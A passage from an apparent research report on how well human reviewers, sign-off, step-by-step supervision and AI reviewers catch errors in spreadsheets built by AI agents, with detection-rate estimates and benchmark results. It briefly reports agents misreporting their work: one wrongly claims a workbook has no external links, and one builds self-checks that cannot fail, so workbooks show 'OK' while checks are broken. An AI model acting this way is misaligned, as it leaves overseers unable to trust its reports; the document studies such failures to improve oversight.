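To answer this, researchers would need to give the same reviewers natural errors made by people and by AI systems on the same task, without telling them which were which. None of these experiments did so. Studies of people supervising AI agents do show that some errors are very easy to miss.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's work was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it contained a silent defect, where nothing looked wrong. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a silent defect. Some ran only general checks that did not test the faulty part of the program, so running more of them would not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

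In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised an agent that could operate a computer. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the first task, five of ten at the second and ten of twelve at the third. Many people looked mainly at the final result instead of the record of the agent's actions, and some checked only when something seemed unlikely. Checking only then cannot catch an error that produces a believable answer. The figures do not include errors that people noticed and corrected, so they don't give a detection rate.

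Faults are also hard to locate when reviewers look only at the result. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a programming agent feedback based only on what its program visibly produced. The agent never completed a whole task successfully. Many different faults can produce the same visible result, so the reviewers could tell that something was wrong but not what it was.

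A reviewer who reads only a spreadsheet's totals can miss errors in the calculations behind them, whoever built the sheet. If an agent built it, there may be nobody in the office who knows how the calculations work. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) argues that generated formulas make a workbook's structure harder to inspect, because the user never had to understand them. When a colleague built the sheet, the reviewer can usually ask them why a cost is missing. An agent can answer questions too, but it may give a plausible explanation for a wrong formula.

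The same work suggests that AI may make fewer small slips but repeat its errors more consistently. Repeated errors would be harder to find by comparing cells. In Bishop and McDaid's workbook, a reviewer could spot the wrong limit of 104 because neighbouring cells used 1.04. If an agent used the wrong limit in the whole row, no cell would stand out. But a reviewer who read any one of those formulas carefully would have a chance of catching all the errors.

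Fewer mechanical errors would also lower the detection rate, even if no particular error became harder to see. In the earlier example of a workbook with 50 mechanical and 50 logic errors, a reviewer with Galletta's detection rates would find 56% of them and leave about 45. If an agent made only five of the mechanical errors but all 50 logic errors, the reviewer would find 48% and leave about 29. A low detection rate on AI work may therefore mean only that the AI made fewer easy errors.

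### Following a spreadsheet agent step by step

One response is to have people watch the work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an Excel agent built for this purpose. The paper cites a survey of data-analysis agents in which up to 27% of failures involved a result that looked correct but hid damage to the underlying data.

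PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user sees what it did and why, along with the formula and the cells involved. They can ask a question, correct just that step, or try an alternative and compare the two versions.

Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts each did one task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the same agent, which did the whole job at once and then summarised its changes. In one task, they had to calculate prices with a lookup formula, summarise costs and colour-code the results. In the other, they had to weight revenue by probabilities from another sheet, total it by priority and deal with duplicates. Each task had five requirements and was short enough to finish in 15 minutes.

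With PISTA, people identified 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 with the plain agent. That difference is about six problems over all 16 sessions and could easily be due to chance. The count also includes problems that the tool pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues did not plant the errors, so the share that people found is unknown. The finished workbooks met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it.

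Participants understood the agent's work better with PISTA. When they explained what the agent had done, they made 4.38 relevant points on average, compared with 2.94 with the plain agent. They also felt more in control and trusted PISTA more, and one said they didn't feel the need to check it as thoroughly. Extra trust has drawbacks when nearly half of the requirements remain unmet. Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that showed the underlying formulas.

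Sabouri and colleagues conclude that taking part in the work helped people catch errors they would have missed in a finished workbook. Several participants said this about particular errors. But the researchers didn't give the same errors to people who saw only the finished workbook, so the experiment can't confirm the conclusion.

### Approving a plan before the agent starts

Another option is to review the agent's plan, which is much shorter than the workbook. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a plan mode for an Excel agent. The agent asks questions about the task, then proposes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which the user can change before any work begins.

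In February 2026, 24 regular spreadsheet users did one task with plan mode and a similar one without it. Half built a personal budget and a weekly schedule, and the other half used large datasets to choose a holiday and a film. They had about 15 minutes for each task.

| | PISTA | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 24 |
| Problems found per session | 2.12, against 1.75 without it | Not counted |
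| Average time | No comparison reported | 10.4 minutes, against 8.8 without it |
| Finished workbooks | 53% of requirements met, against 50% | Similar contents with and without it |

People using plan mode answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only ten of the 24 people changed the first plan it proposed. Two edited the plan directly, although 14 praised being able to do so. Some plans may have needed no changes. Still, being able to step in seems to have made people feel in control whether or not they did so.

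They also asked for fewer changes after the agent had built the workbook. This could mean that the workbooks were closer to what they wanted, or that people who had approved a plan examined the result less closely. The experiment can't show which, because it included no count of errors and a task like choosing a film has no right answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that automation bias may have led people to accept whatever the agent treated as important.

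Plan review could help with omissions, the errors that reviewers of finished work find hardest. The agent might ask how many people are in the crew before it builds the wall sheet, or the user might notice that the plan leaves out a cost. But the plans in this experiment deliberately left out technical detail, so nobody could have used them to find a formula that adds up the wrong cells. Plans can also sound reasonable but be wrong, and Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which such plans easily misled people.

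### No test yet with planted errors in agent-made workbooks

No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors people find in workbooks made by an AI agent. The gap extends beyond spreadsheets. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI model, rather than a person, looked for defects planted in financial briefs that another AI had drafted. The reviewing model could look up individual lines in the companies' accounts. It caught 32% of the defects with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. People checking the same briefs might choose different lines, get tired or misread what they found.

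*HANSEL* (2026) uses a design that would suit workbooks better. Its participants all judged the same eight answers from a web-browsing agent, four right and four wrong. The wrong answers came from faults such as sorting a list incorrectly or searching in the wrong city. Because the answers were the same for everyone and the researchers knew which were wrong, the researchers could compare how well people checked them with different tools.

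## What human sign-off can assure at scale

When AI agents build many workbooks, an organisation may require sign-off, meaning that a named person must approve each workbook before anyone uses it. The detection rates for other spreadsheets give a rough estimate of how many errors would remain after sign-off.

### Errors left after a review

A review lowers the error rate in the earlier formula for a chain of cells. If a share e of the formulas is wrong and the reviewer finds and fixes a share d of the errors, the rate falls to e(1 − d). In a workbook with n distinct formulas, the chance R that at least one error remains is:

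R = 1 − (1 − e(1 − d))^n

A reasonable value for n is 150, about midway between the two counts for the median workbook in Powell and colleagues' audits. The table uses 1% and 0.1% for e, and people in experiments usually have error rates above 1%. Panko cites evidence that repeated testing can reduce errors in software to between 0.1% and 0.3% of lines, so an error rate of 0.1% would be very good.

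| Review | Errors found | Workbooks still wrong if e = 1% | Workbooks still wrong if e = 0.1% | Reading time for 1,000 workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78% | 14% | 0 hours |
| One reviewer | 60% | 45% | 6% | 1,500 hours |
| Team of three | 83% | 23% | 2.5% | 4,500 hours |

The detection rates are Panko's average for people working alone and his result for groups of three. The hours are based on an assumed pace of 100 formulas an hour and don't include meetings or repairs.

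With an error rate of 1%, about 450 of 1,000 workbooks would still contain an error after one person had reviewed and approved each. To reduce that to ten, reviewers would have to find 99.3% of the errors. With an error rate of 0.1%, they would have to find 93%, which is still more than Panko's groups found.

Each extra reviewer also removes fewer errors per hour than the one before. At the 1% rate, the 1,000 workbooks start with about 1,500 errors. The first reviewers remove 900 of them, which takes an hour and 40 minutes per error. Two more reviewers per workbook remove another 345, which takes almost nine hours per error. If errors are ten times rarer, removing each one takes ten times as long.

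These figures assume that reviewers read every formula. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each workbook could approve all 1,000 in 167 hours, but at the same pace per formula would read only about 17 of the 150 formulas in each. If the reviewer found 60% of the errors in those 17, the share of workbooks with an error would fall from 78% to 76%.

### The weakest assumptions

The calculation treats all errors as equally hard to find. For a single reviewer, this doesn't affect the result as long as the average detection rate is right, but that average depends on the mix of errors. If most of an agent's errors were logic errors, which Galletta's first group found 46% of the time, 56% instead of 45% of the workbooks would still be wrong after one review. The formula also leaves out omissions, such as a forgotten cost, because there is no cell to count.

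Differences in how hard errors are to find matter more when reviewers are added, because people tend to miss the same ones. The table allows for this by using the rate Panko's groups actually achieved.

The assumption of a constant detection rate is also doubtful when errors are rare. If rarity lowered the rate from 60% to 41%, as in the earlier example, about 8.5% of workbooks would still be wrong at an error rate of 0.1%, instead of 6%.

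The calculation counts harmless and harmful errors alike. If only one error in ten could change a decision, the 0.1% column would show the share of workbooks with a harmful error when the overall error rate was 1%, which is 6% after one review. This assumes that reviewers find harmful errors as often as harmless ones. Panko found no evidence for the common claim that a quick look catches the most serious errors, and the little research he cites suggests that people are poor at recognising even serious ones.

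Errors may also cluster in some workbooks, since an agent that has misunderstood a task could go wrong in several places. Suppose the 1,500 errors are in 300 workbooks, with five in each. A reviewer with a 60% detection rate would still remove 900 errors, but would have only an 8% chance of finding all five in any one workbook, so about 277 of the 300 workbooks would still contain errors.

### How often agents make errors

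*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on agents. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, dates from October 2026 and has 101 financial modelling tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller about 33 hours. The agent receives instructions and data, and must build the whole model and use it to answer questions.

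Poeltl and colleagues tested more than 20 agents based on eight models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's coding program Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

To pass, an agent had to answer every question correctly and meet nearly all of the other criteria, which numbered up to 125 and included matters such as page breaks. Agents did much better when judged on correct answers alone. The top agent answered every question correctly on 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty, and on 45% of the hardest ones.

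Even these results don't give a cell error rate. One wrong answer fails a task, and one of the harder tasks has 130 questions. If a task succeeded only when all of its formulas were right, and errors were independent, a 59% success rate would mean an error rate per formula of 1.05% if the model needed 50 formulas, 0.35% if it needed 150 and 0.05% if it needed 1,000.

One error can also make many answers wrong. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in November on 21 investment tasks that take professionals about 27 hours each. The best agent, again based on GPT-6 Astra, met 57.6% of the criteria. An agent that chose the wrong earnings figure at the start could then fail the criteria for debt, valuation and returns, so Hahn and colleagues warn against counting failed criteria as separate errors.

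Other errors don't affect the answers. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, describes an agent that added up the wrong range of quarters but still gave the expected answer because the quarterly figures were so similar. With different data, the same formula would give the wrong answer.

*FormulaSPIN* (2026) does report errors per formula, but for a model trained to turn written requests into single formulas. In samples of 300 formulas, 5.7% to 15.7% were wrong, depending on complexity. The best agents must have a far lower error rate on whole workbooks, because at 5.7% a spreadsheet with 150 formulas would almost never be entirely correct.

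Newer results don't fill the gap. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) had agents answer professionals' questions about existing workbooks and data files. The best agent, Gemini 4 Argon, gave fully acceptable answers in 38.3% of attempts, but the questions came from work that AI models had already failed at. On November 19, Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark, which uses research tasks for financial analysts, with 69.47%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

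These results don't show that agents make more errors than people either. Poeltl and colleagues chose not to measure how many of their tasks human modellers would pass, partly because that number would depend on the modellers' experience and how much time they had.

The benchmark is more informative about the kinds of error reviewers will face. The table shows the main causes of wrong answers across all agents.

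| Cause | Share of failed attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing two profit figures that include different items |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Error in building the model | 11% | Leaving out the last of 46 loan payments |
| No check that results make sense | 2% | Letting the share of customers grow past 100% |

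The first two causes account for 85% of the failures by agents based on Claude and GPT models. Most of these failures would count as logic errors, so an organisation that uses the strongest agents should probably assume a detection rate below 60%.

### What accountants recommend

In *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (June 2026), ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says that AI-built models still need close human review and recommends treating them as drafts. The advice draws mainly on the experience of Ian Schnoor, who heads the Financial Modeling Institute, rather than on measured detection rates.

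The checklist has 13 items. Some involve checking how the workbook is built, such as looking for hidden sheets, links to other files and numbers typed into formulas. Others require some knowledge of business, such as checking that forecast sales don't exceed what the company can produce. Schnoor warns against leaving even the simple checks to the AI that built the model, because it has wrongly told him that a workbook had no links to other files.

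ICAEW warns that AI often changes a formula partway across a forecast, so reviewers can't assume that a row contains copies of its first cell. Having to check every cell could greatly increase the reading time. In one MBABench-2.0 workbook, GPT-6 Astra filled 1,200 columns with a total of about 122,000 formulas. If each row repeats a single formula, there are only about 100 distinct formulas, which take an hour to read. Ordinary software can compare the formulas in each row and show the reviewer any that differ.

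The checklist doesn't include comparing the workbook with the original request, although misread instructions were the most common cause of failure in MBABench-2.0. Hidden sheets and external links were rare in those workbooks. A reviewer with little time would probably find more errors by comparing the workbook with the request first.

### Getting more from the reviewers' time

Having people review a workbook separately before they meet is the best-tested way to find more errors, but studies disagree about how large a team is worthwhile. At Lucent, four reviewers found no more defects than two. Panko also reports Weller's records of software inspections, in which teams of four found errors in 2.8% of lines and teams of three in 1.8%. Weller didn't assign the teams at random, so the larger teams may have had worse code to inspect.

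Reviewing only the riskiest formulas saves time but misses many errors. Panko argues that ordinary formulas contain more errors in total because there are so many more of them. Suppose ten complex formulas each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and 140 ordinary ones each have a 0.7% chance. On average, the ordinary formulas would contain about two thirds of the errors. A reviewer who reads only the complex formulas and finds 60% of their errors would then remove about a fifth of the errors in the workbook.

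The complex formulas are still the best place to start, because a reviewer finds more errors per hour there than among the ordinary ones, even if each one takes five times as long to read. Knowing which formulas are risky is harder. *Kale* (2026) describes an experiment with tasks designed around five suspected risks in ordinary spreadsheets. Four of the risks led to errors at rates of 30% to 83%, and the fifth led to none.

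An organisation can also choose which workbooks to review most carefully. With 1,500 hours, it could assign one reviewer to each of 1,000 workbooks, or assign three to each of the 100 most important and one to each of 700 others, leaving 200 unread. At an error rate of 1%, the second plan would leave about 495 workbooks wrong instead of 452, but only 23 of the 100 most important would be wrong instead of 45.

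Dividing the work into smaller pieces may help too. Panko reports that in a set of inspections described by Barnard and Price, reviewers found 72% more errors when the sections of code were smaller. Not every reviewer could improve that much, since one who already finds 60% of errors would then find 103%. Panko also notes that no experiment had varied section size systematically.

Agents often make their spreadsheets hard to review by writing very long formulas on harder tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved one of the hardest tasks in MBABench-2.0, but with nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells. Asking agents for shorter steps would give reviewers more formulas to read, though each would be easier to understand. Supervising an agent step by step divides the work further, but people who did this with PISTA didn't end up with clearly better workbooks.

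### Recalculating the key figures

A reviewer can independently work out only the most important figures and compare them with the workbook's, instead of having someone build the whole workbook a second time. For the wall, this takes a few lines on a calculator.

Checking results against known answers is harder for a large model. Panko points out that most spreadsheets contain calculations that nobody has done another way, so no known answers exist for them. A second model built to supply those answers may have its own errors. The method works better after a change to an approved workbook, because reviewers can use the workbook's earlier results to check that the parts that should have stayed the same did.

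Agents make a second version much easier to produce. ICAEW suggests giving the AI the same request again in slightly different words and comparing the results. The comparison will reveal errors that differ between attempts, but not a misunderstanding that both share. On one MBABench-2.0 task, seven agents gave the company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the question asked for the cash-flow movement, 26.4 million, so comparing any two of their answers would not have revealed the error. It is therefore safer for a person to recalculate the key figures from the original request.

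The checks that agents build into their own workbooks are a poor substitute for human review. In one case that Poeltl and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. This check could not fail, because an average always lies within that range. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, the overall result was "OK" although some of the checks had stopped working.

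### Using AI for part of the review

AI reviewers could reduce the hours people need to spend on review. In *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health-Economic Model?*, Ribes, Szende and colleagues planted 72 errors in a real workbook for judging whether a cancer treatment is worth its cost, with 24 sheets and about 91,000 formula cells. They made one copy for each error and another with all 72, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review every copy three times.

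| | One error per workbook | All 72 errors together |
|---|---|---|
| Found in at least two of three reviews | 81% | 46% |
| Found in at least one of three reviews | 89% | 71% |

When each error was planted in its own copy of the workbook, a single review by the model found about 80% of them. Three independent reviews at that rate would find 99%, but the model's three reviews together found only 89% because it mostly missed the same errors each time. The errors it missed were valid formulas with believable results. Finding some of them required checking the workbook against its sources, which the model didn't have.

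The reviews also marked a median of eight cells per workbook. For 1,000 workbooks, people would have about 8,000 cells to look at, which would take 133 hours at a minute each, compared with 1,500 hours for reading everything. They could spend some of the time saved comparing the workbooks with their sources. Newer models may find more of the errors, but nobody has shown how well people would find the ones that remain.

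### Planting test errors in ordinary work

An organisation can measure its own reviewers by planting errors in some of the workbooks they check, and use Mills's method to estimate how many other errors remain. If a reviewer finds six of ten planted errors and nine others:

other errors originally present = 9 / 0.6 = 15

The reviewer has found nine of those 15, so about six remain.

With only ten planted errors, the estimate is very rough, and anywhere from one to 25 unplanted errors could plausibly remain. If reviewers found 60 of 100 planted errors and 90 unplanted errors across many workbooks, the best estimate would be that 60 unplanted errors remained, with a plausible range of about 39 to 91.

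Planting one error in each of 100 workbooks would also be more realistic than planting ten in each of 10 workbooks. At an error rate of 1%, a workbook with 150 formulas has 1.5 errors on average, so adding ten would make it unusually bad. Ribes and colleagues' results show that the number of errors in a workbook can strongly affect how many an AI reviewer finds, and the same might be true of human reviewers.

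The main objection, as with Mills's original use of the method, is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The AI system that graded MBABench-2.0 missed 3.4% of the faults that Poeltl and colleagues planted to test it, but 11.1% of the faults that experts identified in agents' workbooks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because in the planted test the system had to look for only one kind of fault at a time.

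People may not show the same gap, because Aurigemma and Panko's students found natural errors about as often as others had found planted errors of the same kind. To keep planted errors realistic, an organisation could record the errors agents have made and plant similar ones, including misread instructions and missing items.

Someone also has to remove the planted errors afterwards. A reviewer who finds 60% of them will leave 40% in the workbook, and a forgotten one could do real damage. Planting them in a copy is safer, but then someone has to transfer the reviewer's corrections of genuine errors to the original.

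### The case for and against relying on sign-off

Sign-off makes one person responsible for the workbook. As Schnoor says in ICAEW's advice, people will still want to ask a human questions. Someone who expects those questions has a reason to reject a workbook they can't understand, even if they haven't found an error in it. But there is little evidence that signing something makes people better at finding errors.

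A person who knows the business can also notice problems that don't show in the formulas. In one of Hahn and colleagues' tasks, agents correctly applied the payment rules for a drug royalty to a forecast that left out a sales channel. In another, a different closing date would have saved the buyer $1.25 million. Several agents based on leading models found that the buyer could choose the date, but none of them noticed the saving. An experienced colleague might have spotted either problem without reading many formulas.

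A brief look can catch obvious errors, such as blank answers or a market estimate 50 times too large. But technical failures and implausible results made up only about 17% of failed attempts in MBABench-2.0, and the stronger agents fail in these ways less often.

Sign-off can make a workbook seem much safer than it is. A signature looks the same after ten minutes of review as after a full review by three people, but the share of workbooks still wrong is 76% in the ten-minute example and 23% for the three-person review in the table. People who receive an approved workbook may then check it less carefully. They could judge the approval better if it came with a record of which formulas the reviewer read, which figures the reviewer recalculated and how many planted errors the reviewer usually finds.
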